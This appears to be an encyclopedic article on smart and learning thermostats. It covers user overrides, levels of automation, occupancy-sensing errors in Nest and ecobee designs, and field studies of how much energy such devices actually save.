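# Taking routine control away from users: smart thermostats, automation complacency and AI controllers that people can override

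## Thermostats, overrides and levels of automation

A thermostat keeps a room or building near a chosen temperature by switching heating or cooling equipment on and off. For most of the device's history, people set that temperature by hand. Some newer models, sold as smart or learning thermostats, sense whether anyone is home, learn a household's habits and change the temperature without asking. Aircraft autopilots and driver-assistance systems also make routine decisions while a person remains able to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have debated for decades whether this arrangement reduces mistakes or leaves people inattentive and unprepared when the machine goes wrong. The thermostat is a useful case because it makes only a few decisions, and the person who can override it is usually affected by the result.

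### Four kinds of thermostat

The setpoint is the temperature a thermostat is set to hold. A setback is a setpoint that uses less energy while people are away or asleep, so it is lower than usual in winter and higher than usual in summer. *How people use thermostats in homes* (Peffer, Pritoni and colleagues, 2011) traces the automatic setback to a 1906 Honeywell model, which used a clock to turn the heat down at night and up in the morning. The paper also reports the rule of thumb behind much later policy. The rule, which came from computer models of the 1970s, is that an eight-hour setback every night cuts natural gas use by roughly 1% for each degree Fahrenheit.

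Even a manual thermostat automates the decision of when to start the furnace. It compares the measured temperature with the setpoint and starts the furnace when the room falls too far below it, typically by about one degree Fahrenheit. The resident chooses the setpoint, and types of thermostat differ in how much of that choice they leave to the resident.

A programmable thermostat adds a clock and a stored schedule. The resident still makes the decisions, but in advance, perhaps once a year, and the device carries them out. The resident can interrupt the schedule in two ways. A temporary change lasts until the next scheduled period, while a hold lasts until someone cancels it and in effect turns the device back into a manual thermostat. Peffer and colleagues use "override" only for the temporary change, but both are overrides in the broader sense of a person's action that replaces or stops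 what a controller is doing.

Remote control lets residents set their thermostats from a distance, and it can also let someone else set them. Electricity companies want to adjust cooperating customers' thermostats directly at times of peak demand, because this costs them less than building new power stations.

Learning thermostats are the most automated. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) describes them in *One in eight U.S. homes uses a programmed thermostat* (2017) as devices that observe household behaviour and create a temperature profile without the user's intervention. EIA uses "smart" and "learning" interchangeably in that article, but elsewhere it applies "smart" to any programmable thermostat with a network connection, so a "smart" thermostat may not be a learning one.

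| Kind | Who chooses the setpoint for an occupied home | Who decides when a setback starts and ends | How a person overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Resident | Resident, by hand each time | Turning the dial is the normal control |
| Programmable | Resident, in advance | Resident, in advance | Temporary change or hold |
| Remotely controlled | Resident, from anywhere | Resident, or at times an electricity company | Wall unit, phone or web page |
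| Learning | Device, from the resident's earlier choices | Device, from sensors or a learned schedule | Wall unit or phone; the device may also learn from the change |

Woolley and Peffer's *Occupancy Sensing Adaptive Thermostat Controls* sorts the devices in the last row by what determines the setback and what ends it. In the simplest design, the user picks a fixed setback temperature, and the normal setpoint returns when a sensor detects someone. In a second design, the user specifies how long they will wait for comfort, and the thermostat uses the building's learned recovery rate to calculate how far the temperature can drift. A third learns when people usually come home and warms the rooms beforehand, within limits that the user sets.

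The fourth design has no occupancy sensor. It lets the temperature drift over a widening range until somebody overrides it, and it learns the household's schedule and preferences from those overrides. Overrides are therefore the controller's main source of information, and a person who is uncomfortable but does nothing is counted as satisfied. Woolley and Peffer add that a thermostat might push people's tolerance in this way and still keep them satisfied, because simply having some control over the temperature improves satisfaction. That is a reason not to treat satisfaction with an override as evidence that the override has much effect.

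### Why designers took the schedule away from owners

Many owners of programmable thermostats never set a schedule. In *How People Actually Use Thermostats*, Meier, Aragon and colleagues (2010) surveyed 81 people online, and 89% said they rarely or never set a weekday or weekend program. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small and unrepresentative, but they also cite readings that the manufacturer Carrier took directly from 35,471 thermostats in New York and California. Of those thermostats, 53% were in hold mode, which overrides the schedule.

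People describe their own thermostats inaccurately, so readings from the device matter. In a third study, Meier and colleagues had a weatherization organisation question 20 low-income families in Wisconsin and photograph their thermostats. About 85% of the respondents said they used the programming features, but the photographs showed 30% of the thermostats running a program and 45% in hold mode. National surveys have the same weakness. Peffer and colleagues note that the number of households reporting a programmable thermostat fell from 44.9 million in 1997 to 25.1 million in 2001, when the federal survey added a clarifying phrase to its question.

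Later work found a similar pattern. Pritoni, Meier and colleagues recruited respondents through an online crowdsourcing service and paid them to upload pictures of their thermostats. About 40% of the owners of programmable models did not use the programming features, and another 33% had overridden them. EIA reported that in the 2015 national survey, more than two-thirds of households with both central air conditioning and a programmable thermostat controlled the temperature without programming it. That figure is self-reported and covers only cooling. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it seems safe to say that around half of programmable thermostats, and perhaps more, were not running a programmed schedule.

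The interface was part of the trouble. Meier and colleagues asked six people to do four ordinary tasks on two thermostats. Four needed help to open the cover over one model's programming buttons, and only one used the proper hold mode to prepare for a two-week holiday. In separate interviews, some residents were nervous about using the device at all; one said, "I don't want to mess it up."

Better controls would not have helped everyone, however. Woolley and Peffer mention an informal survey in which at least half of the respondents had schedules too variable for regular programming, and Peffer and colleagues cite a national survey in which about 51% of homes had someone in all day. A household with someone home all day loses little by ignoring the daytime setback. Leaving a thermostat in hold is therefore not always a mistake, and the number of unprogrammed thermostats overstates how many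 errors automation could remove.

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began certifying programmable thermostats in 1995 under Energy Star, its label for energy-efficient products. In a letter to manufacturers, EPA (2006) cited five field studies in which programmable thermostats produced no significant savings over non-programmable models. The agency presumed that user behaviour was the cause. Peffer and colleagues report that in such studies, people who already turned the heat down by hand kept doing so, and people who had never done it did not start. A few years later the trade paper ACHR News, in *EnergyStar Is Examining Thermostat Approach*, quoted EPA's conclusion that "the units themselves cause no significant behavior change." The agency suspended the certification on December 31, 2009. Its notice, ENERGY STAR's *Programmable Thermostats Specification*, acknowledges that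 the devices could save significant energy but says that questions remained about whether they did.

This finding alone was not a reason to take the decision away from people. In 2006 EPA proposed a campaign to teach them to use setbacks. By 2009 it wanted a new specification that rewarded usability, and Meier and colleagues also argued for better interfaces. The makers of learning thermostats instead tried to remove the need to program a schedule. Aarish and Jones, in *Smart Thermostats and the Triple Bottom Line*, describe the schedule-learning features as a way of "shifting the burden of programming from the user to the thermostat." EPA eventually accepted such devices, completing its first specification for smart thermostats in December 2016. ENERGY STAR's *Smart Thermostat FAQ* explains that a certified model has to demonstrate savings in real homes, with real people interacting with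 it.

### Stages and levels of automation

All of these devices are automatic in some respect, so comparing them requires specifying which parts of a task each one automates. Human-factors researchers commonly use a scheme from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine may take over any of these stages and leave the others to a person. For instance, a thermostat could detect an empty house and send the owner a message suggesting a setback, which would automate the sensing and the inference but leave the choice to the owner.

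Within a stage, the machine can have more or less authority. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, set out the usual ten-level scale, which applies most naturally to choosing an action:

- At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, a narrowed selection or a single suggestion.
- At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
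- At levels 7 to 9 it acts without asking. It always informs the person at level 7, informs the person only on request at level 8, and itself determines whether to inform anyone at level 9.
- At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

In aviation, for example, a system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground but lets the pilot ignore it is at level 4. A system that takes control if the pilot fails to act is between levels 5 and 8, depending on how much time it gives the pilot and what it tells them.

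A thermostat that detects an absence and changes the setpoint automates all four stages. It collects signals from a motion sensor or a phone, infers that the house is empty, selects the setback and switches off the furnace. The old round dial already sensed the temperature and ran the furnace by itself, so the new parts are the inference about people and the choice of setpoint based on it. For that choice, the device is at level 7 if it notifies the resident's phone each time, and closer to level 8 if it only shows the new setting on its wall display. A version that announced the setback and waited ten minutes for an objection would be at level 6, though a resident who was asleep would be unlikely to object in time.

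Thermostats at the same level of automation can also differ in how much of the decision they take over. One that applies a setback temperature chosen by the owner takes over less than one that sets its own limit on how cold the house may get. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for the overall amount, which depends on both the stages a machine covers and its authority within each. Experiments have linked a higher degree of automation to better routine performance and to worse performance by people after the automation fails.

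Jamieson and Skraaning are among the scheme's critics. In an exchange with the researcher Kaber, they agree that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that outcomes probably depend on more than human information processing. It is safest to treat the levels as a description of who does what, rather than a prediction of how a particular household or control room will behave.

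Levels 7, 8 and 9 of the scale also don't specify whether the person can reverse the action afterwards, which matters for thermostats. They differ only in what the person is told. A learning thermostat changes the setpoint without permission, but the resident can change it back. The resident no longer has routine control, meaning the ordinary, repeated decisions that a controller makes when nothing is wrong, but still has an override.

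Hornbæk and colleagues describe a comparison between sharing control with a machine and riding a horse. On a familiar road, the rider can keep the reins loose and tighten them if the horse strays. The researchers conclude that both loose and tight control should be available when the two partners have different abilities. They also warn that common strategies for dividing work between people and machines, such as automating whatever can be automated, do not guarantee that a human keeps final control. Designers have to provide for that separately.

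### Three outcomes that need separate evidence

Suppose a house has a winter setpoint of 68°F and a setback of 60°F, and its thermostat uses sensors to infer whether anyone is home. The thermostat can make a false away error, treating an occupied home as empty and letting the residents get cold, or a missed away error, treating an empty home as occupied and heating it unnecessarily.

One outcome to measure is how many routine errors the thermostat prevents, compared with what the same household would have done without it. Those errors include leaving for work with the heating on. A thermostat that wrongly switches to away mode once a month could still do better than a forgetful owner, at least on energy use.

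Whether anyone notices the remaining errors is a separate outcome. People usually notice a false away because they are home to feel it, although someone asleep may not feel it for hours. A missed away makes nobody uncomfortable and only slightly raises the bill, which a resident can easily blame on the weather. People who have stopped checking the thermostat because it is usually right will be slower to notice either error.

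The third outcome is override failure, in which a person notices a problem and tries to intervene, but the attempt is blocked, ignored, reversed or too late. The resident turns the setpoint back to 68°F, but the wall unit does not respond, or the device returns to 60°F an hour later because its sensor still detects nobody. Sometimes the command works but the house takes too long to warm up. Attentiveness does not prevent this kind of failure, and a working dial helps only residents who notice that something is wrong.

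These outcomes can move in different directions, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A lower heating bill may mean that the thermostat missed fewer absences, or that it repeatedly turned the heating down while people were home and they put up with it. Override counts are just as ambiguous. A household that rarely touches its thermostat may have a controller that suits it, but it may also have stopped paying attention or learned that turning the dial makes no difference.

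## How a thermostat senses an empty home and acts on it

Suppose the last resident of the example house, which has a setpoint of 68°F and a setback of 60°F, leaves at 9 a.m. The thermostat has to infer that the house is empty, then choose how far to let the temperature fall and when to start reheating. Most errors start with inferring whether anyone is home, and the later choices affect how serious each error is.

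### Why motion sensors miss people

The standard sensor is a passive infrared detector, which reacts when something warm moves across its field of view. Lu, Sookoor and colleagues (2010), in *The Smart Thermostat*, used wireless motion and door sensors that cost about $5 each. A motion sensor can miss someone who is reading or asleep, or who is in a room it doesn't cover. Poor coverage is a particular problem when the sensor is built into the thermostat. Matsuoka, Astier and colleagues (2015), in *Control unit with automatic setback capability*, a patent on the technique behind the Nest learning thermostat, mention units behind a bookshelf or at the end of a dead-end hallway. A pet or a nearby window can also trigger a sensor when nobody is home.

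*Long-Term field testing of the accuracy and HVAC energy savings potential* (2025) reports both kinds of error from a 20-month test in a single-family home in Texas. The home had a commercial smart thermostat, several occupancy sensors and a separate device that tracked whether people were there. The sensors were right 83.8% of the time. They reported somebody in 12.8% of the cases where nobody was present, which leads to missed aways. They failed to report anyone in 47.4% of the cases where somebody was present, which leads to false aways. Around midnight that failure rate was nearly 100%, because sleepers hardly move, and the residents' comfort suffered significantly.

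Sensors can be 84% accurate and still miss people almost half the time if the space they monitor is usually empty. Under the standard definitions, the three figures are consistent only if the space was occupied about 10% of the time. That would be low for a whole house, so the figures may describe individual rooms. Either way, the overall accuracy mostly reflects how well the sensors recognised an empty space, and is a poor measure of how well they detected people at home.

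This was only one house. *Field testing of the energy-saving potential of an occupancy presence sensing system* (Pang, Smith-Cortez and colleagues, 2023) reported a milder effect in an earlier apartment test. The temperature was off its setpoint for slightly more hours at night, possibly because the sensors failed to detect people who were asleep, but not for significantly more hours during the day.

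### How long to wait

The simplest remedy is to wait before concluding that a quiet house is empty. Lu and colleagues tested this on sensor recordings from eight homes. Their rule treated a home as active whenever a sensor fired, and as inactive once no sensor had fired for a fixed time. With a five-minute wait, the rule labelled 78% of events correctly, but it sometimes mistook quiet residents for absent or sleeping ones. Waits of up to two hours reduced or eliminated that error, but they kept the heating on for longer after people had left and lowered overall accuracy.

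The Auto-Away feature on the original Nest, released in 2011, waited for about two hours without movement before changing the temperature to a level set by the user (Yang and Newman, 2013, *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*). With that delay, the furnace in the example house would hold 68°F until about 11 a.m.

The patent by Matsuoka and colleagues explains the reasoning behind Auto-Away, although not every detail necessarily reached the product. The sensor takes one or two readings a second, and the thermostat groups them into five-minute blocks. A block counts as occupied if, for instance, more than two of its readings show movement. Auto-Away starts after 24 empty blocks in a row, or two hours. The inventors wanted the delay to be long enough that quiet reading, short naps and walks to the mailbox wouldn't trigger it.

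The inventors also used data from real households. For every movement the sensors detected, they recorded how long afterwards further movements occurred, then added up the results. The curve fell to a low point at around 120 minutes and began to rise again at around 150. They set the waiting time at 120 minutes and used the 30-minute difference as a period at the start of each setback when the thermostat ignores movement. A resident who wakes from a nap just after Auto-Away has started can therefore walk past the sensor for half an hour without restoring the heat, although turning the dial works immediately. After that period, movement in two consecutive blocks ends the setback.

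Several other rules in the patent reduce false aways:

- In homes, Auto-Away does not operate between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. This protects sleepers, but it also means that the thermostat ignores an evening out.
- It does not replace a temperature that a resident has set by hand until the next scheduled change. Someone who is home sick can turn up the heat and go back to bed.
- A thermostat stops using its own sensor for Auto-Away if the readings are a poor guide to when people are around.
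- If a house has several thermostats, they should all agree before any of them switches to away.

The waiting time can also change. If a resident turns the heat back up within 30 minutes of a setback, the thermostat adds 30 minutes to the wait. If several setbacks pass without a correction, it can shorten the wait. The thermostat therefore treats a resident as absent if they sleep through a mistaken setback or put on a sweater instead of turning up the heat.

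### When a setback is worth the risk

A waiting time is an indirect way of choosing how sure the thermostat should be before it acts. The choice is easier to see with explicit costs. Let P be the probability that the home is empty, S the saving from a setback if it is, and D the cost of the discomfort if it isn't. On average, a setback is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the expected discomfort:

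P × S > (1 − P) × D, or equivalently P > D / (D + S).

Suppose a setback saves 10 cents in an empty house and residents would pay 90 cents to avoid being wrongly left in the cold. A setback is then worthwhile only if the probability that the house is empty is above 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.9. If the thermostat estimates that probability at 95%, a setback saves 9.5 cents and costs 4.5 cents on average. At 80%, it saves 8 cents and costs 18.

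The effect of moving the threshold becomes clear over many decisions. In a hypothetical set of 200 quiet spells, the house is 95% likely to be empty in 100, 80% likely in 50 and 50% likely in the other 50. If those probabilities are accurate, the house will be empty in about 160 of the spells.

| Set back when P exceeds | False aways | Missed aways | Energy saved | Discomfort cost | Net benefit |
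|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | 160 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 65 | $9.50 | $4.50 | $5.00 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 25 | $13.50 | $13.50 | $0 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 0 | $16.00 | $36.00 | −$20.00 |

In this example, lowering the threshold always saves more energy, even after it starts to make the household worse off, so someone who looked only at the energy bill would choose the worst setting in the table.

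By the Texas figures, a single sensor reading is weak evidence that a home is empty. A reading of "nobody here" was about 1.8 times as likely when the space was empty as when it was occupied (87.2% against 47.4%). If the probability that the home is empty starts at 50%, one such reading raises it to only about 65%. It would have to start at about 83% for one reading to raise it to the 0.9 threshold. The reading might therefore justify a setback at 11 a.m. on a workday but not on a Sunday afternoon.

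A long run of readings that detect no one is stronger evidence of an empty home than a single such reading, but weaker than it would be if the readings were independent. Someone asleep at 2:00 will probably still be asleep at 2:05, so the second reading adds little to the first.

One version of the Nest design uses background probabilities of this kind. The thermostat builds a profile of how likely the home is to be occupied at each time of day. When that probability falls below, say, 20%, it can start a setback without the full two-hour wait, unless the sensors pick up a lot of activity. If this is read as requiring a 0.8 probability that the home is empty, it treats the harm from a false away as four times as large as the benefit of a correct setback. The patent also suggests letting users pick a "highly aggressive" option that cuts the wait to 45 minutes. Choosing it would in effect lower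 the threshold without requiring users to specify how much discomfort matters to them.

In practice, S and D are not fixed. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Occupancy Sensor Errors on Energy Savings and Thermal Comfort*, Pinheiro, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated the effects of sensor errors on homes. Overlooking a resident had no immediate effect on comfort, presumably because a house takes time to cool or warm up. But when such errors were frequent, temperatures could stay more than 3°C (5.4°F) from the target for long periods. The discomfort from a false away therefore depends on how long it lasts, which depends on how soon someone notices and overrides it.

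A related study, *Quantifying the impact of occupancy sensor errors on energy savings, thermal comfort* (Pinheiro, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used data from the Texas home to calibrate more than 10,000 simulations across seven climate zones. Moderate sensor sensitivity, from 0.4 to 0.7, gave the best balance between energy savings and comfort, and high accuracy did not guarantee the best outcome. This makes sense because accuracy gives equal weight to missing someone who is home and detecting someone who isn't, while households usually mind one error more than the other. The best setting for a given home depends on how much its residents mind the cold.

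### Estimating occupancy instead of waiting

Lu and colleagues tried to avoid the long wait by making better use of the sensors. They put motion sensors in the rooms and contact switches on the doors of eight homes, each with one to three residents, for one or two weeks. Their controller used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating a state that cannot be observed directly. The possible states were away, active (someone is home and awake) and asleep.

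The model updates its estimate every five minutes. It uses how often the home moves from each state to the others, the time of day in four-hour blocks, the number of times the sensors fired, and which of them fired. Silence after the front door opens at 9 a.m. suggests that people have left, while silence after late-night activity in the bathroom and bedroom suggests that they have gone to bed. The researchers also added a rule by hand that prevents the model from returning to the asleep state in the morning once people have got up, so it is more likely to classify a quiet house as empty.

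The model labelled 88% of events correctly, against 78% for the best version of the simple waiting rule. It did almost as well with three to five well-placed sensors as with 12 to 20. However, the researchers trained it separately for each home on days they had labelled by hand, with daily interviews to resolve unclear cases, and tested it on the remaining day. A newly installed thermostat has no such labels, so a commercial version might do worse.

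The controller also had to choose when to start heating again. The timing mattered because the modelled house had an efficient but slow heat pump and an electric backup heater that was much faster but used far more energy. The heat pump took about 15 minutes to warm the house by one degree Fahrenheit, so recovering from a typical eight-degree setback took two hours.

To choose a preheating time, the controller considers each possible time t by which the house could be warm and compares it with every recorded arrival time:

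- If the residents arrived before t, the cost is the energy needed to heat the house quickly with the backup heater.
- If they arrived at t or later, the cost is the energy needed to preheat with the heat pump and then keep the house warm until they came.

The thermostat averages the energy each preheating time would have used across all past arrivals and picks the time with the lowest average. For one person's weekday arrivals over about a month, the best time was 6:04 p.m., and preheating used 9% less energy on average than waiting for the person to come home. The calculation minimises energy use without accounting for discomfort, so a resident who comes home early has to wait for the backup heater to warm the home.

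The controller also had to choose how far to let the temperature drift. As soon as it detected an empty home, it used a deep setback, to 50°F in winter or 104°F in summer. At the earliest recorded arrival time, it switched to a shallower setback so that the house could recover faster. Letting the temperature drift five degrees further for one hour saved about as much energy as five extra hours of ordinary setback. A deep setback also makes a false away more unpleasant, so it raises D as well as S and requires stronger evidence that nobody is home.

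Lu and colleagues estimated that their controller would save 28% of heating and cooling energy on average, compared with 6.8% for a simple reactive thermostat. They calculated these savings by feeding the occupancy recordings from the eight homes into a computer model of a single house, which they had checked against that house's real energy use, and simulating two weeks each in January and July. The controller never ran the heating in any of the eight homes. The baseline was a thermostat that held the setpoint all day and night, so a household that already turned the heat down by hand would save less.

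Savings varied widely between homes. In the four with regular absences, the reactive thermostat saved 20.6% and the new controller 38.4%. In the other four, where someone was usually home, the new controller saved 17.4%, but the reactive thermostat raised energy use by 6.9% on average and by as much as 10% in one home, because it kept switching the heating off and then needed the inefficient backup heater to warm the house again. In a house like this, wrongly detecting that everyone has left can waste energy as well as make people cold.

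That comparison may be unfair to reactive thermostats. The simulated one waited only five minutes before a setback, while a commercial model the researchers examined waited 60 minutes by default. They chose five minutes to keep discomfort similar in both systems, and argued that a longer wait would only have reduced the savings. This is plausible for homes that were empty for hours, but less clear for the four homes where energy use rose, because a longer wait would have prevented many of the energy-intensive recoveries. The researchers also tested only one type of heating equipment, and a house without an inefficient backup heater might not have the same problem.

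Better detection added little to the energy savings in the one home where Lu and colleagues added the features one at a time. Replacing the simple rule with the statistical model raised the saving from 22.0% to 23.2%, and deep setbacks and preheating then raised it to 34.0%. The model did improve comfort, cutting the time that residents spent at the wrong temperature from 107 minutes a day to 56. Across all eight homes, the new controller still left people more than 1°C from the setpoint for an average of 48 minutes a day, so the paper's claim to save energy "without sacrificing comfort" is too strong.

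### Learning the ordinary schedule

Auto-Away deals with unexpected absences. The original Nest took its everyday setpoints from a second feature, Auto-Schedule. According to Yang and Newman, Auto-Schedule needed about a week to produce a first schedule, which it then adjusted continually. *Energy efficiency promoting schedule learning algorithms for intelligent thermostat* (Matsuoka, Astier and colleagues, 2016), another of the company's patents, describes one way of doing this.

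In this design, the thermostat starts the heating season at a constant 62°F, which many people find uncomfortable, so that residents have a reason to turn the dial. Each manual change expires after about two hours, so anyone who still wants the heat has to turn the dial again. In the patent's example, a resident chooses 72°F at 7:15 a.m., goes out for the day, and chooses 68°F at 5:20 p.m. and 69°F at 7:45 p.m. The next day's schedule is 72°F from 7:15 to 9:15 a.m. and 69°F from 5:20 to 9:45 p.m., with 62°F the rest of the time. The inventors found that changes lasting less than 30 minutes annoyed people, while changes lasting more than six hours hid when they were out or asleep.

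Once a schedule is running, manual changes on three consecutive days can alter it if they are within five degrees and an hour of each other. The thermostat either updates the schedule and notifies the user or suggests the update first. Users who don't want to program the thermostat therefore have to adjust it by hand more at the beginning.

Auto-Away can also change the schedule. The earlier patent gives the example of a retiree who starts volunteering at a library on Wednesdays. If Auto-Away starts on two or three Wednesdays and nobody corrects it, the thermostat adds a regular Wednesday setback. A retiree who is upstairs can prevent this by coming down to turn up the heat, but if they put up with the cold, the thermostat's repeated mistake can become part of the schedule.

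Nest Labs redesigned Auto-Schedule in 2014. Its white paper *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) explains that people in early trials were unhappy when the thermostat chose energy-saving temperatures they had never set. The company concluded that Auto-Schedule should use only temperatures the customer had selected. The new version also considered whether people were home and treated a lack of interaction as a sign of satisfaction.

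In a six-week trial, people with the new version adjusted the temperature 8% less often and edited the schedule 31% less often than people who kept the old version but thought they had the new one. Fewer corrections alone do not show that the schedule was better, but a survey afterwards gives that explanation some support. In the survey, 46% of people with the new version preferred it to their previous experience, compared with 36% of those who only thought they had it.

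### What current Nest and ecobee models do differently

The main change to the Nest is its use of phones. Google's *Learn more about Home/Away Assist* describes a system that combines activity sensors with a geofence, a large area around the home whose boundary the phone can detect. Google's *Learn about presence-based automations* describes a newer version that can also use signals from speakers, televisions and other devices. If phone location is on, the home can switch to away when the last participating phone leaves, without a two-hour wait. Movement detected around that time may delay the switch, in case someone is still there.

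Phone location lets a thermostat detect someone who isn't moving, since a phone reports the same location whether its owner is awake or asleep. But a phone left on the kitchen table can make an empty house look occupied, and someone visiting a neighbour may still be inside the geofence. Only the other sensors can detect a babysitter or a child without a participating phone. Google says the feature works best when everyone in the home shares their location.

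Google explains that any activity detected by a Nest product, or the return of one participating phone, is enough to switch the home back from away. Users can move a device that reacts too often or turn off its motion sensing. The app also shows ten days of switches, with some of the reasons, which makes it easier to tell a bad sensor from a bad phone signal.

Current Nests do not preheat the way Lu and colleagues proposed, at least during an automatic setback. Google says that while the thermostat is using its energy-saving Eco Temperatures, it will not start the equipment early to meet a scheduled temperature. The heating may start a few minutes before a resident gets home, when they cross the geofence. But the example house would still need about two hours to recover if it had cooled to 60°F and had the slow heat pump from the 2010 study.

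Ecobee, another manufacturer, relies more on sensors in separate rooms. These let the thermostat detect people in more of the home, although a motion sensor in a bedroom can still miss someone who is asleep. According to Smart Home Starter's *How Long Do Ecobee Sensors Stay Occupied?*, the Follow Me mode, which gives more weight to the temperature in occupied rooms, counts a room as occupied for 30 minutes after the last movement. Smart Home/Away, which can change the setting for the whole home, waits two hours, the same as the original Nest. The shorter wait suits Follow Me because shifting heating between rooms by mistake does less harm than setting back the whole house by mistake. Owners can turn each mode on or off, including through outside software such as Home Assistant, which has a *Set occupancy modes* action.

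## Whether automatic control saved energy

Lu and colleagues only simulated their controller's savings, but other researchers have since measured energy use in buildings with several kinds of automatic thermostat. Their results range from savings of almost 30% to slight increases in energy use. This is partly because the devices took over different parts of the decision. Much of the remaining variation depends on the building and on how well its occupants had managed without the device.

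### Empty bedrooms next to occupied ones

*Do occupancy-responsive learning thermostats save energy?* (Pritoni, Woolley and Modera, 2016) studied three five-storey residence halls at the University of California, Davis. Each hall had 110 bedrooms, and every bedroom received a thermostat with a motion detector. A light sensor helped the thermostat distinguish a sleeping student from an empty room. Students still chose the setpoint for an occupied room, within limits. The thermostat inferred when the room was empty and chose a setback from which the room could quickly return to the setpoint.

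For 13 months, the researchers turned the occupancy features on and off in alternate weeks in two of the halls. They used the "off" weeks to model how much energy each hall would have used in the "on" weeks without the features, given the weather and the number of people present. This is a strong design because it compares each hall with itself over the same seasons.

During term, the occupancy features cut cooling energy by 3–10% and heating energy by 6–8%. An engineering consultant's simulation had predicted 10–25% for cooling and 20–50% for heating. In the summer break, when conference guests used the halls and occupancy never exceeded 21%, the same thermostats cut cooling energy by 21% in one hall and 29% in the other.

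During term, average occupancy in the halls was only 60–70%. The thermostats worked as intended, and the cooling units in empty rooms almost never ran. But the empty rooms stayed nearly as cool as before, most likely because their heat passed into the corridors and the occupied rooms next door, where other equipment had to remove it. In a companion paper, *Why occupancy-responsive adaptive thermostats do not always save*, Woolley, Pritoni and colleagues compare the pattern of empty rooms during term to a checkerboard. In summer, by contrast, whole blocks of rooms were empty at once and could warm up together.

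Many term-time absences were also too short to save much energy. Woolley and colleagues simulated a single room in hot weather to see where the savings come from. When the occupant leaves, the cooling switches off and the room warms up. If the room reaches the setback temperature, the cooling restarts but has less work to do. When the occupant returns, the equipment has to work harder to cool the room again. In the simulation, this extra work nearly cancelled the energy saved while the room warmed up, so most of the saving came from the time spent at the setback temperature.

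Suppose it is 95°F outside, the setpoint is 75°F and the setback is 80°F. Heat enters the room roughly in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. Keeping the room at 80°F cuts that difference from 20 degrees to 15, which saves a quarter of the cooling energy for as long as the room stays there. But if a student goes to class for an hour and the room warms by only one degree, it averages half a degree above the setpoint, and the saving is about 2.5% of an hour's cooling.

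These results are also a reason to distrust the savings that thermostats report to their owners. Pritoni and colleagues note that many smart thermostats estimate savings from how long the equipment runs. In the residence halls, that method would have shown savings of nearly 100% for each empty room, even though the building's energy use hardly changed.

### Larger savings in single homes

Occupancy control saved more energy in the Texas home in *Long-Term field testing of the accuracy and HVAC energy savings potential*. The researchers again alternated weeks with and without it, this time for 20 months. During the 2023 cooling season, it saved 1,958 kilowatt-hours, or 17.6%, and up to 35% on some days. An empty house can warm up throughout because neighbours' air conditioners don't cool it.

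The sensors often missed sleeping residents, so part of the 17.6% saving may have come from letting the house get too warm while people were in bed, and the saving can't all be counted as energy the household had been wasting. The home also had longer periods of high electricity demand on summer afternoons, which could strain the local grid if many homes did the same.

Savings came with some discomfort in an apartment test too. *Quantification of HVAC energy savings through occupancy presence sensors* (Pang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that occupancy control saved 19–24% of cooling energy, but residents' comfort ratings fell from neutral to slightly dissatisfied. Each of these studies covers only one dwelling, so they can't show what a typical household would save.

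Larger samples show how much households differ. In *Evaluation of the Space Heating and Cooling Energy Savings of Smart Thermostats*, Parker, Sutherland and Chasar compared cooling energy before and after 22 Florida homes switched to Nest thermostats. On a day averaging 80°F outdoors, the homes used 9.3% less on average, but the median saving was 4.7%. One home used 35% less and another used 15% more. In total, seven of the 22 used more than before.

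The researchers attributed these increases largely to how people had used their old thermostats. Some had been running a sensible program, and others had carefully adjusted a manual thermostat. The homes without savings were often cooler after the Nest was installed, so it had replaced settings that used less energy than its own.

A before-and-after comparison can also understate savings. Parker and colleagues found signs that the air conditioners were losing 1–4% of their performance each year. A thermostat that saved 3% could therefore appear to save nothing.

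### The choice of baseline

As the Florida results illustrate, a percentage saving depends on what the thermostat is compared with, and that choice can affect the figure more than the thermostat does. A rule of thumb is that an eight-hour daily setback saves 1% for each degree. If an automatic thermostat lowers the example house's winter setpoint from 68°F to 60°F for eight hours every day, the house will therefore use 92% of the energy it would need at a constant 68°F.

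| What the household did before | Energy use before | Energy use with the automatic thermostat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the house at 68°F all the time | 100 | 92 | 8% less |
| Lowered it to 60°F by hand on three days out of four | 94 | 92 | 2% less |
| Lowered it to 60°F by hand every day | 92 | 92 | None |
| Lowered it to 55°F by hand every day | 87 | 92 | 6% more |

Manufacturers have tended to use the most favourable comparison. In 2019, ecobee advertised savings of "up to 23%" of heating and cooling energy, relative to a home kept at a constant temperature. The same saving would be a smaller percentage of the whole bill.

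Another difficulty is selection bias, which arises when people who get a device differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their energy use. Merski (2023), in *Smart Homes + Active Homeowners = Massive Conservation*, analysed four summers in Texas homes in a research network. Thermostats that sensed occupancy and adjusted themselves were associated with 24.5% lower summer electricity demand, while adjusting the thermostat by hand before leaving home was associated with 11.9% lower use.

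Merski's model adjusted only for home size and differences in temperature between summers, so it does not show that automation worked twice as well as diligence. People who buy a smart thermostat may also have better insulation, a newer air conditioner or a stronger interest in saving energy, and the model's estimate for the thermostat would include the effects of all these.

*Thriller in Asilomar*, by Lieb, Dimetrosky and Rubado, describes an Oregon pilot that partly avoided this problem. The local energy-efficiency organisation randomly assigned interested households to buy either a Nest or a Honeywell Lyric thermostat, both at a steep discount. Compared with similar homes outside the pilot, the Nest homes used about 6% less gas for heating and the Lyric homes about 5% more.

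Volunteers may differ from other gas customers, so neither figure is reliable on its own. Only about 8% of the customers who received an email responded, and 35% of those who qualified bought the thermostat. When the researchers counted everyone they had assigned, including people who never bought one, the estimates were in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect. The difference between the two models is more convincing because both groups were volunteers.

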